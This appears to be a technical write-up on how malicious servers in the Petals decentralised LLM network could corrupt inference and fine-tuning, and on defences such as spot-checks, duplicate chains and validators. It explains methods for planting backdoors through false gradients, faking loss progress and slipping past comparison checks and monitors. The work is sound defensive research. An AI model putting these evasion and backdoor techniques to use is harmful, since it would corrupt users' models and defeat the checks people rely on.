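A Petals client could disguise a check as a server replacement. When a server is lost, the client sends saved inputs to a replacement, and replaying a server's work to check it would require the same inputs. A volunteer who received them could not tell whether their server was replacing another or checking it. But if clients sent activations from real conversations to extra servers for checking, more strangers could try to recover the text.

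Lin and Zhang would audit only some of the real jobs. After the worker delivers its result and signs a receipt, a random number published afterward determines whether the job is audited. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the market's operators can't secretly exempt workers they favor.

### What a ban records

When a client bans a server that failed to respond, the ban isn't shared with other clients. A validator's ban would have to reach the whole swarm, and Appendix H doesn't explain how. Validators could publish a signed list of banned servers in the shared directory for clients to check before building a chain.

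Letting every client add to the ban list would spread warnings faster, but an attacker could get honest servers banned and become the only source of certain blocks. A useful entry would include the test and the server's answer, so that others could repeat the computation. It would also include the date of the failed test, so that people could review replies they had received through that server.

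A ban applies to a server's identifier, not to the person who runs it. The Petals FAQ's instructions for setting up a private test swarm include a command that starts a server with a specified identity file. A banned operator could presumably use a new file and return with the same GPU and downloaded weights. Blocking IP addresses would be a crude alternative, because home IP addresses change and several people may share one.

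Taking away points would hurt an established server more than a ban alone, but a new identity has no points to lose. Lin and Zhang deal with this by auditing new workers heavily. In their examples, a worker goes through about 16 to 26 audits before its withheld earnings reach their normal level, and the audits become less frequent as those earnings grow. An operator who returns under a new name has to start again.

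Petals validators could do something similar by testing each new server 300 times before clients used it. This would catch most servers that cheat on at least 1% of requests. An operator could still compute correctly during the tests and start cheating afterwards.

### Earning trust through spot-checks

Volunteer computing projects faced the same problem long before Petals. SETI@home, for example, sent pieces of radio-telescope data to hundreds of thousands of volunteers, who could return false results. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) compared two defences. *Voting* gives the same job to several volunteers and accepts a result when enough of them agree, so every job runs at least twice. *Spot-checking* tests only a random share of the work.

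A companion paper, *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives the mathematics. Let f be the share of volunteers who are saboteurs, q the share of jobs that the project checks, and n the number of jobs each volunteer receives. If the project bans a saboteur for good and redoes all of that person's earlier work, the average share of wrong results is at most about

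f/(1 − f) × 1/(q × n × e), where e ≈ 2.718

If the saboteur can instead leave after l jobs and come back under a new identity, the limit rises to about

f/(q × l)

If 5% of volunteers are saboteurs, 10% of jobs are checked and each volunteer does 200 jobs, a lasting ban keeps errors to about 0.1%. If saboteurs change identity every 20 jobs, the limit is 2.5%, 25 times as high.

These limits are too optimistic for Petals because they depend on redoing a caught volunteer's work before anyone uses it. A scientific project can wait until a batch ends, but a Petals user reads the reply as it is generated. The model behind these limits also assumes that saboteurs cheat at random, so it doesn't cover attacks that start only after a trigger.

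Sarmenta also combined voting and spot-checking in a measure called *credibility*, the estimated probability that a result is right. It rises when volunteers agree on the result and when those volunteers have passed many spot-checks. The project repeats a job until the result's credibility reaches a chosen threshold, so jobs done by volunteers with good records need fewer repeats.

In simulations with 200 volunteers, a fifth of them saboteurs, this method reduced the error rate to one in a million with about three times the original work. Simple majority voting would have needed more than 32 times the original work, by extrapolation. A variant that treated agreement between volunteers as a kind of spot-check needed a little over 2.5 times, even without lasting bans.

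Petals clients could use credibility to choose servers, but each server's credibility would need to be very high because every server in a chain has to be right. If each of 22 servers has a credibility of 99.9%, the chain's credibility is 0.999^22, or 97.8%.

### Running the same request through two chains

Appendix H also suggests a defence that needs no validators. A client runs its data through several *disjoint* chains (chains with no server in common) and compares the outputs. If chains are chosen at random, the chance that two of them both include a malicious server is roughly the square of the chance that one does. In the table, 5% of servers are assumed to be malicious.

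| Servers per chain | A single chain includes a malicious server | Both chains do | At least one of the two does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 2% | 26% |
| 14 | 51% | 26% | 76% |
| 22 | 68% | 46% | 90% |

If only one chain returns a wrong result, the client detects a mismatch. It would usually detect one even if both were wrong, because two unrelated faults are unlikely to produce the same output. The 46% for long chains is therefore an upper bound on how often an attacker would get past the comparison.

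An operator with servers in both chains might be able to get an altered reply past the comparison. If the same prompt reached both chains at the same time, that would be a strong sign that the client was comparing them. The operator could alter replies only in that case, making the same change in both chains. It would be hard to match the change exactly from different positions in the model, so the client should compare the final activations as well as the words.

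A comparison of duplicate chains also has to allow for randomness. If the client samples separately from each chain's output, two honest chains will soon produce different texts. Using the same random numbers for both isn't enough, because a rounding difference can still change a token. At the 98% agreement per token that Karvonen and colleagues observed in honest runs, two 200-token replies would match completely only about 2% of the time. Because the Petals client picks the tokens itself, it can choose each token from one chain's output, send that token to both chains, and check that their activations agree within a tolerance.

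A mismatch shows that at least one chain went wrong, but the client can't tell from it which chain was wrong, which server caused the error or whether it was intentional. A third chain could break the tie if at least two of the three were clean. If 5% of servers were malicious, this would be true 94% of the time for chains of 3 servers but only 25% for chains of 22.

Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) use the same principle in Gaia, a network where people run customised language models on their own computers. They found that comparing a machine with its peers can reveal that it is running the wrong model, as long as most of the group is honest. In Petals, most long chains can include a dishonest server even when 95% of servers are honest.

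Comparing after each server would work much better. The client could send the same input to two servers with the same blocks and compare their outputs before moving on. An attacker would then need both servers at the same stage. For 22 stages, the chance of this happening at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.05²)^22 ≈ 5%

instead of 46%. A mismatch would also narrow the fault down to two servers. The paired servers wouldn't need identical sets of blocks, because Borzunov and colleagues let clients request only part of what a server holds. The drawback is speed, since the client would have to wait for the slower server at every stage.

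Any duplication at least doubles the computation. It might not halve the speed, because when Borzunov and colleagues had eight clients use 12 simulated servers at once, each client slowed down by only about 20%. But a second chain has to use servers that the client would not otherwise have chosen, and it is impossible if only one server holds a particular block. It also gives a second set of strangers access to activations from the prompt.

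All the chains could agree on a wrong answer if every server runs a software release with the same bug. A validator that used this release to compute its reference results would miss the bug too.

### What users can run today

Petals appears never to have added validators or swarm-wide bans. Appendix H describes them as possible extensions, and the Petals package page for the latest release, version 2.2.0.post1, mentions neither.

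A user with some programming experience could still compare chains with the released software, by using the `allowed_servers` option to restrict two clients to lists of servers that don't overlap. According to Borzunov and colleagues, a session returns the final activations to the user's own code, so the user could send the same tokens through both sessions and compare the activations at each step. They would have to write the comparison themselves and run it on trusted servers first, to learn how much results from honest servers normally differ.

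## How a malicious server can corrupt fine-tuning

Petals users can also fine-tune a model for their own tasks, relying on the same volunteers. Servers then calculate gradients as well as activations, and a false gradient can ruin the training even if every activation is correct.

Borzunov and colleagues estimate that training all of BLOOM's weights would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory. Petals users therefore leave the model's own weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. These can form a *soft prompt*, a handful of trainable vectors that the client puts before the text as if they were the embeddings of extra words, or an *adapter*, a small trainable module inside the model. The client stores the added weights, and only the client changes them.

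### One training step

Suppose a user wants to sort product reviews into good and bad with a soft prompt and a *classifier*, a small set of weights that turns the model's final activations into a probability for each label. One training step goes like this:

1. The client looks up the embeddings for a batch of reviews and puts the soft prompt in front of each review.
2. It sends the result through the chain. The servers run their blocks in order, and the client receives the final activations.
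3. The client applies its classifier, compares the predictions with the correct labels and calculates the loss.
4. The client calculates the classifier's gradient itself. It also calculates the gradient for the final activations and sends that to the last server.
5. The same servers now work in reverse order. Each one receives the gradient for its outputs and returns the gradient for its inputs.
6. The first server's inputs included the soft prompt, so its reply contains the prompt's gradient. The client moves the prompt and the classifier a small step against their gradients, which should lower the loss, and starts the next batch.

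One of Borzunov and colleagues' tests used a prompt of 16 vectors. For BLOOM, that is 229,376 numbers, and a classifier with two labels adds 28,672. Training doesn't change the servers' 176 billion parameters, so many people can train on the same servers without interfering with each other. A malicious server can harm the training only through the numbers it returns.

### How a false gradient reaches the prompt

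Each server's effect on the gradient is described by its *Jacobian*, a table that lists how fast each of its outputs changes with each of its inputs. For a chain of k servers, the gradient at the start of the chain is

g × J(k) × … × J(2) × J(1)

where g is the gradient for the final activations and J(1) is the first server's Jacobian. The entries at the prompt's positions are the prompt's gradient. Servers never write out these enormous tables, but each reply should equal the gradient the server received multiplied by its Jacobian.

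A malicious server can return any tensor of the right shape, which amounts to replacing the Jacobian of its blocks with one it chooses. The client has no copy of the blocks, so it can't tell the difference.

A tiny model with two servers shows the effect. The first server multiplies its input by 2 and the second by 1.5, so their Jacobians are also 2 and 1.5. The input is 1. For simplicity, the client adds the prompt value p to the input instead of placing it alongside, so the output is 3 × (1 + p). The target is 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

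With p = 0, the output is 3 and the loss is 3²/2 = 4.5. The gradient for the output is 3, so the gradient for the prompt is 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9. The table compares an honest step with one where the first server flips the sign of its reply.

| | Honest servers | First server flips the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the step | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient the client receives | 9 | −9 |
| New prompt value | −0.9 | 0.9 |
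| Output with the new prompt | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Loss after the step | 0.045 | 16.245 |

Both servers returned correct forward results throughout, since 5.7 is the correct output for a prompt of 0.9. Checking only the activations would therefore reveal no error.

### Which added weights a server can reach

Suppose the second of four servers is malicious, and the user is training an adapter between each pair of consecutive servers, as well as a soft prompt and a classifier. The gradient for any added weight depends on the activations entering it and the gradient returned from the servers after it.

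| Added weights | False gradient from the second server | False activations from the second server |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | wrong update | wrong update, because the gradient comes from a false forward pass |
| Adapter before the second server | wrong update | wrong update, for the same reason |
| Adapters after the second server | correct update in this step | wrong update, because their input is false |
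| Classifier | correct update in this step | wrong update, because its input is false |

A false gradient travels backwards, so it reaches only the added weights before the server. The weights after the server get a correct update in that step, but in the next step the damaged prompt changes the activations they receive. False activations affect the later weights directly and the earlier ones through the loss. In *prefix tuning*, which adds trainable vectors at every block, a server also returns the gradients for the vectors in its own blocks and can falsify them.

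*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for training across many machines. It adds that activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, which leaves more room for a damaging change.

A malicious server's position also affects how much control its operator has. If the second server returns a false gradient, an honest first server multiplies it by its own Jacobian before it reaches the prompt. The operator can predict the result only if they know the first server's inputs. If the first server is malicious, it sends its false gradient directly to the client.

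### Stalling or degrading the training

The simplest sabotage is to stop the added weights from learning anything useful. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several models across six kinds of GPU and let an attacker take over a random stage in some of the steps. In one attack, the stage sent back random noise instead of the gradient. With noise in 70% of steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 53 to 2,065. At 30%, perplexity only doubled on web text, and on a set of paper abstracts it was lower than without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without an attack had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely.

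Slight damage is harder to notice, and a lazy operator could cause it without meaning to. Borzunov and colleagues measured 273 tokens per second in the forward pass and 83 in the backward pass, for a batch of 32 texts and a 16-vector prompt. The backward pass took about three quarters of the total time, so an operator saves far more computing time by faking gradients than activations. If the server returned zeros as gradients, the prompt would stop changing while the classifier kept learning. The loss could still fall, and the user might conclude that the task was difficult.

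In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.82 without an attack. The loss was 3.94 when attackers returned zeros as gradients, 3.89 when they flipped the gradients' signs, and 9.6 when they sent random numbers. A loss of 3.89 means perplexity was about 7% higher than normal, which few people would recognise as sabotage. But only a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. Flipped gradients could do much more harm to a client that depends on one chain of servers.

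In both studies, the workers also trained their own layers, so the studies don't directly show that a malicious server could stall a Petals client's fine-tuning or slightly damage the result. Both are safe inferences, though, because the arithmetic requires only that a server can return a false gradient.

### Steering the added weights

An operator might instead want the trained classifier to work normally but label as good every review of a certain brand. A hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as the brand's name, is called a *backdoor*.

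A malicious first server would be well placed to install one in a soft prompt. With the simplest training rule, the client subtracts the step size times the returned gradient from the current prompt. To move the prompt to any value it likes, the server can return

(current prompt − wanted prompt) / step size

In the tiny model, a reply of −50 would move the prompt from 0 to 5. The client sends the current prompt along with the text in every step, so the operator sees it and can estimate the step size from how the prompt moved after earlier replies. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so the server would probably need many steps instead of one.

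The operator would also need a harmful prompt to aim for, and could train one in advance on a copy of the public model. Small sets of added weights have enough capacity to hold a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists an attack that used prefix tuning to plant backdoors in models that summarise and generate text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors into LoRA adapters, the most common kind of added weights. The attacker controlled the training data in those attacks, so they don't show that a remote server can plant a backdoor.

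For a task that generates text, the operator would know the whole model, including the public output embeddings. A private classifier makes the attack harder because the operator can't see its weights, which also keep changing during training.

An attacker could also keep the true gradient and add a small extra one. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes tampered model code that does this on the user's machine. The code adds a term that is zero in the forward pass, so the reported loss doesn't change, but the term's gradient trains the model to memorise chosen strings. A Petals server could get the same effect by computing the forward pass correctly and adding its own gradient in the backward pass.

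The closest experiments with remote servers come from *split learning*, in which a client trains the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, point out that the server's gradients fully determine what such a client learns. They describe an attack that plants a backdoor in three stages:

1. The server trains its own version of the client's layers on similar data, some of it containing the trigger.
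2. It trains a second network to tell the outputs of those layers from the client's.
3. It sends the client gradients that make the two harder to tell apart, so the client's layers come to behave like the server's.

Other results are less favourable to the attacker. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) gave their attacker large, obvious triggers and plenty of poisoned data. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on handwritten digits, but mostly failed on harder images and when the client kept more of the layers. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that when clients are honest, the server cannot access the raw input or insert a trigger.

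These obstacles are smaller for the first server in a Petals chain. It can read the text and replace words in it, and no client layers sit between its reply and the soft prompt. Tajalli and colleagues' server, by contrast, had to work through layers that processed only clean images. Their failures are a better guide to what a server in the middle of the chain could do.

Nobody has yet shown the full attack against a client that trains only added weights. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, the attacker altered the weights of its own stage, and the paper leaves parameter-efficient training to future work.

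### Checking both passes

A check on fine-tuning has to cover both the forward and backward passes. A server stores nothing between the two, so for the backward pass the client resends the server's inputs along with the gradient for its outputs. A checker needs only those two arrays and the server's reply to repeat the computation and compare the results. It doesn't have to rebuild an attention cache first, as it would for text generation.

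The tolerance must suit the size of the gradients. Suppose a check allows any activation to be off by 0.01, and a typical gradient entry is 0.0001. Flipping the entry's sign changes it by only 0.0002, so the check would accept a reversed gradient. The relative distance avoids this problem because a reversed gradient is always 200% away from the correct one. Training also often uses *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network and would make two honest machines disagree. Lu and colleagues omitted dropout from their experiments so that duplicate layers would match.

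One proposed defense is for each stage to hold a copy of the previous stage's layers and check its work before continuing. Gradients are checked the same way in reverse. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, full duplication catches every attack but halves the training speed. Their own monitor avoids recomputation by comparing activations and gradients with running averages from earlier steps. In the main tests, it caught nearly all the attacks on activations but none of the flipped gradients. One likely reason is that honest gradients vary so much between batches that a flipped one doesn't stand out.

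A client could save computation by checking only some batches, but a few bad steps may be enough to do damage. If it checks 10% of batches, there is a 59% chance that five false gradients in a row will all go unchecked.

Trusted validators could test backward passes too. These tests should be fairly easy to disguise, because an ordinary fine-tuning request is also a single pass.

### Why a falling loss proves little

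The client calculates the loss from the activations it receives, so a server that falsifies both the forward and backward passes can hide the damage. If the second server in the tiny model, rather than the first, flips the gradient, the prompt again moves to 0.9, and the correct output is now 5.7. If the second server then returns 0.3, the client calculates a loss of 0.045, which matches the expected progress exactly, while the true loss is 16.245.

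With real reviews, the last server would need the labels to fake such progress. It can often work them out from the gradients the client sends it, and Lu and colleagues cite a method that recovered labels from gradients with 100% accuracy. If the client trains on the same reviews a second time, the server could return one pattern of activations for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The classifier would learn to recognise these patterns and appear almost perfect, but it would be useless on an honest chain.

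The client can test this by repeating a batch on a chain that shares no servers with the first, using the same reviews, prompt and labels, and comparing the final activations and the prompt's gradient. No sampling is involved, so two honest chains should agree within the tolerance. The client can also wait for the comparison before it updates the added weights. If the chains disagree, it can then skip the batch or try a third chain, and the weights are unharmed.

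The client can also detect a false gradient by running a forward pass through a chain of honest servers. If it raises the prompt in the tiny model from 0 to 0.01, the loss rises from 4.5 to about 4.59, as expected from the correct gradient of 9. With the false gradient of −9, the client would expect the loss to fall to 4.41. In a real swarm, the client would have to change the prompt enough for the effect on the loss to show up despite rounding, and the test could miss a small extra gradient of the kind a backdoor might use.

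Split-learning researchers have designed tests that need no second server. In *SplitGuard* (2021), the client gives some examples random labels and checks whether the gradients change as they should. This exposes a server that ignores the labels and trains toward a different goal. A server that flips the gradients' sign would pass, because its replies still depend on the labels. Erdoğan and colleagues have the client train the entire network briefly on about 1% of its data, then look for replies that don't resemble the gradients from that run. A Petals client can't hold the entire network, but it could run this short training on trusted servers.

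### Splitting a batch among servers

Petals divides large batches into *micro-batches* of 1,024 tokens. A batch of 64 reviews, at 128 tokens each, makes eight micro-batches, and the client can send these to different servers and average the gradients. One malicious server then controls an eighth of the average instead of all of it.

Sending each micro-batch through its own chain of servers spreads the risk without reducing it. If 5% of servers are malicious and each chain has three servers, the chance that a batch passes through at least one malicious server rises from 14% to 71%. The expected share of corrupted work stays at 14%. But the client gets many slightly wrong updates instead of a few completely wrong ones, and honest gradients can outweigh the false ones.

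They do so only if the false gradient is a normal size. The table shows the tiny model again, now with eight equal micro-batches, one of them on a malicious server. *Gradient clipping* shrinks any gradient above a set limit to that limit, which is 9 here.

| What the malicious server returns | Average gradient | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the honest value | 9 | 0.045 |
| −9 | 6.75 | 0.475 |
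| −99 | −4.5 | 9.46 |
| −99, but the client clips each gradient before averaging | 6.75 | 0.475 |

Clipping is normally applied after averaging, which would not have helped in the third case because the average of −4.5 was already within the limit. With a single chain, clipping can limit how far one bad step moves the prompt, but it can't fix the step's direction, and a flipped gradient has the same length as the correct one.

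The client could also take the median of the eight gradients, which in this example is 9. Researchers have developed many such methods for *federated learning*, in which each participant trains a copy of the whole model. Lu and colleagues argue that these methods don't work for a model split across machines, because each stage receives results from only one predecessor and has nothing to compare them with. A Petals client that splits its batches can make comparisons, since every chain returns a gradient for the same prompt. But the gradients still differ because the reviews differ, and an altered gradient can go unnoticed if it stays within that normal variation. When Dolatabadi and colleagues' attackers sent gradients with noise of a normal size, the monitor caught only 75% to 79% of them.

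Splitting a batch also helps less if one server handles several of the micro-batches, and a malicious server could get most of them by exaggerating its speed. The client would have to limit how many micro-batches it sends to any one server, or to any group of servers it suspects belong to the same person.

### What a validation set can catch

A *validation set* is a group of labelled examples that the client leaves out of training and uses to test the result. The client has to run this test on trusted servers, because a malicious server could return correct activations during the test, or false ones that make the result look better. On trusted servers, the test would expose a stalled prompt or a classifier that works only with one server's false activations.

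An accuracy test could easily miss slight damage. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 reviews typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance. A server that lowered the accuracy to 88% would be hard to detect without testing on thousands of reviews, and the user would also need to know that honest training reaches 90%.

A backdoor could leave the score unchanged, because the validation reviews would probably not contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, the validation loss barely changed, although the trigger word made the model answer 94% of unsafe prompts. The user could add reviews that mention particular brands or topics, but would have to guess which ones the operator chose.

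## Where the damage from fine-tuning ends up

Damage from fine-tuning lasts longer than damage from text generation. The client keeps the trained soft prompt, classifier or adapter and uses it with every later request, so corrupted training can spoil results months later, even if every server then computes correctly. During text generation, the user may act on a wrong answer, but the error doesn't carry over to the next session, which starts with empty attention caches and often uses a different chain of servers.

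In the tiny model with two servers, the flipped gradient left the client with a prompt that gives 5.7 instead of 0.3, even when every server in the chain is honest. Rerunning the servers' work would reveal no fault, because the error is now in the client's own file.

Some damage depends on whether the malicious server is still in the chain. If the server shifted its activations throughout training, the classifier was trained on shifted activations and will do badly on an honest chain, which the user would probably notice. A backdoor can also depend on the server. Tajalli and colleagues think their attack worked on handwritten digits because the client's few layers let the large trigger pass through to the server's half of the network, which had learned to respond to it. In Petals, a backdoor of that kind would disappear once the client switched to honest servers. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and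 Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes another team's attack, which steers the training of the client's half to match a model the attacker has prepared, so the backdoor would stay with the client.

### Why other clients are unaffected

Because fine-tuning never changes the servers' weights, one client's ruined soft prompt doesn't affect anyone else. According to Borzunov and colleagues, a server treats a client's soft prompt as ordinary input activations. A malicious server could harm several clients only by sending false results to each of them. Any affected client can get the original model back by deleting the added weights.

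### How a corrupted module can spread

The damage can still reach other people if the user publishes the trained module. Petals supports sharing through the Hugging Face Hub, a website for publishing models. As Borzunov and colleagues describe it, the user uploads the module's weights and code to a Git repository and tags it with the task and the base model. Other people find the module by filtering for those tags, which don't record whose servers were used in training.

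The publisher may not know anything is wrong. Anyone who downloads the module gets the corrupted weights, even if they run the base model entirely on their own hardware. Reading the module's code wouldn't reveal the corruption, because a remote server sends the client only numbers and can't change the code. A file hash would show that the module hasn't changed since publication, but the corruption happened before that.

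The 2022 Petals paper also suggests updating the main model one day. A new version would be an extra group of layers, and clients would choose which version to use. If such an update came from training on volunteers' machines, a corrupted update would reach every client that chose it.

### Adapters that servers host

Servers can also hold adapters themselves. According to the release notes for Petals 2.0.0 on GitHub, a volunteer can load LoRA adapters when starting a server, and a client can then request one by name. The developers' example is Guanaco, an adapter that turns LLaMA into a chatbot. Each server publishes a list of its adapters in the shared directory.

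A LoRA adapter adds a small correction to some of a block's weight matrices. For an input x, a matrix W then gives

output = W x + B (A x)

where A and B are the adapter's two small matrices. Each server applies the corrections for its own blocks. If it leaves the adapter out, it returns W x, which is the base model's result. If it uses another adapter, the client gets a different correction.

Adapters take up GPU memory, so a lazy operator has a reason to leave them out. The Petals developers changed the server to account for this memory when it decides how many blocks to hold. An operator could list adapters without loading them and use the space for another block. If a server with a tenth of the model's blocks did this, the reply would come from a model missing a tenth of its adapter, and the user might see only a slightly worse chatbot.

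A malicious operator could swap in an adapter that behaves normally until a trigger appears. During inference, this is another way to return wrong activations, so the harm ends when the server leaves the chain. But if the client is training a soft prompt at the time, training will fit the prompt to the swapped adapter, and the effect will remain after the server leaves.

To detect a swap, a checker has to load the same adapter and repeat the computation. A validator that tested only the base model would pass a server that cheats only when a client asks for an adapter. Honest servers could also return different outputs, because the developers' example names the adapter's repository but not a version. If the repository's owner changed the adapter, servers that loaded it at different times could hold different weights.

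A corrupted adapter from the Hub can also spread through servers that host it. A volunteer could load it without knowing it was corrupted, and it would affect the outputs of every client that requested it from that server. The server would be applying the adapter correctly, so a check against the published file would pass.

### When servers train the weights they hold

Many other decentralised systems train the whole model, with each machine holding one stage and updating that stage's weights after every batch. A corrupted update then becomes part of the shared model. Most experiments on sabotage in split language models concern such systems.

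Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported some of the earliest experiments in *Position*, a conference paper first released as a preprint in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, each split across six machines. They tested the backward attack, in which a malicious stage sends noise instead of gradients, and a forward attack, in which it flips the sign of its activations. The table shows perplexity after training (lower is better), rounded to whole numbers, with the attacker active in 30% or 70% of steps.

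| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 30% | Forward, 70% | Backward, 30% | Backward, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 30 | 25 | 52 | 28 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 23 | 21 | 1,384 | 56 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
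| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At 70%, both attacks usually damaged the model severely. The paper reports that perplexity rose to more than 200 times its original value, but the largest increase in these results is about 87-fold. At 30%, seven of the twelve attacked models did better than those trained without an attack, so the unattacked models, which had probably overfitted, are a poor baseline for measuring mild damage.

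Lu and colleagues' preprint also tested BLOOM models separately, with the forward attack taking place in half of the steps. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the attack raised perplexity from 59 to 818 on paper abstracts and from 103 to 3,077 on web pages. With a defence that detects the attack and skips the two suspected stages for that step, perplexity was 28 on the abstracts and 53 on the web pages, lower than without any attack.

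These attacks make the model visibly worse. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, from researchers at the decentralised-computing company Gensyn and several universities, tests one that is harder to notice. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on finance conversations and split it into four equal stages, with the attacker in control of the second. Before training, the attacker prepared an altered version of that stage that made the model answer unsafe requests when a trigger word appeared. During training, the attacker gradually blended this alteration into the stage's weights.

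The model still learned the finance task, but the trigger cut the share of safe replies to unsafe prompts from 80% to 6%. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like one trained without an attack. That model also gave unsafe replies to 20% of these prompts, because the finance training had weakened its safeguards. The researchers then gave the attacked model extra safety training, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. When the attacker inserted the whole alteration at the start, the validation loss jumped, and the safety training later removed the backdoor. These results come from one small model and one dataset, so the percentages may not hold for a model the size of BLOOM.

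A replay might not reveal this attack, because the stage calculates its activations correctly from the weights it holds. The checker would have to verify how those weights changed during training. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary of the study, warns that verification methods based on learning may offer no security against the attack.

SENTINEL, the running-average monitor by Dolatabadi and colleagues, is built for this kind of training and runs on trusted machines between the stages. In tests with models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 workers, it scored above 90% on F1, a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. It catches strong attacks more reliably than weak ones, and it requires all workers to be honest for a period at the start of training.

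### Which results apply to Petals

A Petals server can't make its altered weights part of what the user keeps, so the Gensyn paper is too broad in suggesting that its attack threatens systems like Petals. The table separates the findings that depend on servers owning their weights from those that don't.

| Finding | Does it apply to Petals? |
|---|---|
| False activations and gradients can ruin training (Lu and colleagues) | Yes, but the damage is limited to the client's added weights |
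| Perplexity can rise into the thousands (Lu and colleagues) | The figures don't carry over, because the servers were training the whole model |
| An altered stage can respond to a trigger (Gensyn) | Probably, while that server is in the chain |
| The hidden behaviour stays in the finished model (Gensyn) | No, this depends on the server's weights becoming part of the model |
| Running averages can expose strong attacks (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | Probably, but Petals allows a stricter check |

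The attack in the third row would be fairly easy to carry out. The Gensyn attacker prepared its stage while all the other stages kept their original weights. Weights in a Petals swarm always stay fixed, so a server could simply load the altered blocks. Nothing in particular would push a soft prompt trained through that server to learn the hidden behaviour, so the backdoor would probably disappear on a chain of honest servers. To make it last, an attacker would have to corrupt the soft prompt through false gradients, which has not yet been demonstrated.

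The stricter check in the last row is to recompute the server's output. A Petals server's weights should always match the published ones, so a checker can download those and compute the correct output at any time. In a system where weights change after every batch, the checker would also need a trustworthy copy of the latest weights.

### Testing a finished module

A user who doubts a module should run it on trusted hardware, such as a private swarm or a single computer that uses offloading. Offloading is practical for sorting reviews because the computer can process many texts each time it loads a layer. Borzunov and colleagues measured 109 tokens per second for BLOOM on one RTX 3090 with large batches. At that speed, 200 reviews of 128 tokens, each with a 16-vector prompt, would take less than five minutes, and 5,000 would take just under two hours. Text generation is much slower to test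 this way. The same setup produced 0.043 tokens per second, so a single 200-token reply would take 78 minutes.

The user could also train a second module on a chain that shares no servers with the first, then run both modules on trusted hardware with the same reviews and look at the reviews they label differently. Some disagreement is normal, but disagreements that cluster around one brand or topic would be suspicious. Comparing the two sets of weights directly would tell the user little, since different soft prompts can do the same job and small rounding differences can add up over many steps. If the same operator had servers in both chains, both modules could have the same fault.

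Keeping a record of the training takes less computation than training twice. For a 16-vector prompt and a two-label classifier on BLOOM, the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight come to about 4 MB per step, or about 4 GB for a run of 1,000 steps. The user could later pick 100 steps at random and recompute their gradients on trusted hardware. If 5% of the steps had false gradients large enough to detect, this would find at least one of them 99% of the time. The user could then look for the earliest false gradient and resume from the weights saved just before it.

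### Retraining

Without such a record, the safest remedy is to delete the module and train a new one on trusted servers. At the speeds Borzunov and colleagues report for three servers with data-centre GPUs, a training step with 32 reviews would take about 65 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take about 18 hours. The base model doesn't need repair, whereas in a system where servers own the weights, the project would have to restore a clean copy of every affected stage.

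Continuing to train the suspect module is riskier. Ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the module's response to it. The backdoor in Gensyn's study often survived further training, which was safety training that didn't include the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues had a similar result with an image classifier. When they retrained its last layer on clean images of digits, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 57%, but it fell below 4% when they retrained the layer for letters or clothing. In both studies, the backdoor could be in layers that a Petals client doesn't own, so the results are only a rough guide to how long a backdoor would last in a soft prompt.

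### Why a rare behaviour can pass every test

Suppose a corrupted classifier labels every review of one brand as good, and the brand appears in one review in 1,000. The chance that a test set of 200 reviews doesn't mention it at all is

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

A test set of 5,000 reviews would include about five that mention the brand. If half of those are negative, the backdoor adds two or three errors. A classifier that is right 90% of the time already makes about 500 errors on that set, and the number typically varies by about 21 by chance, so the extra errors would not be noticeable in the score. They would also be easy to miss among the disagreements between two modules.

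A more focused test would change one thing at a time. The user could take 20 clearly bad reviews, insert each of 1,000 brand names in turn, and look for a name that changes the label to good. That is 20,000 short texts, or a little over seven hours of offloading at the speed above. The test would expose this backdoor if the brand were on the list, but it would miss a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase or by a combination of words that the user never thought to try.
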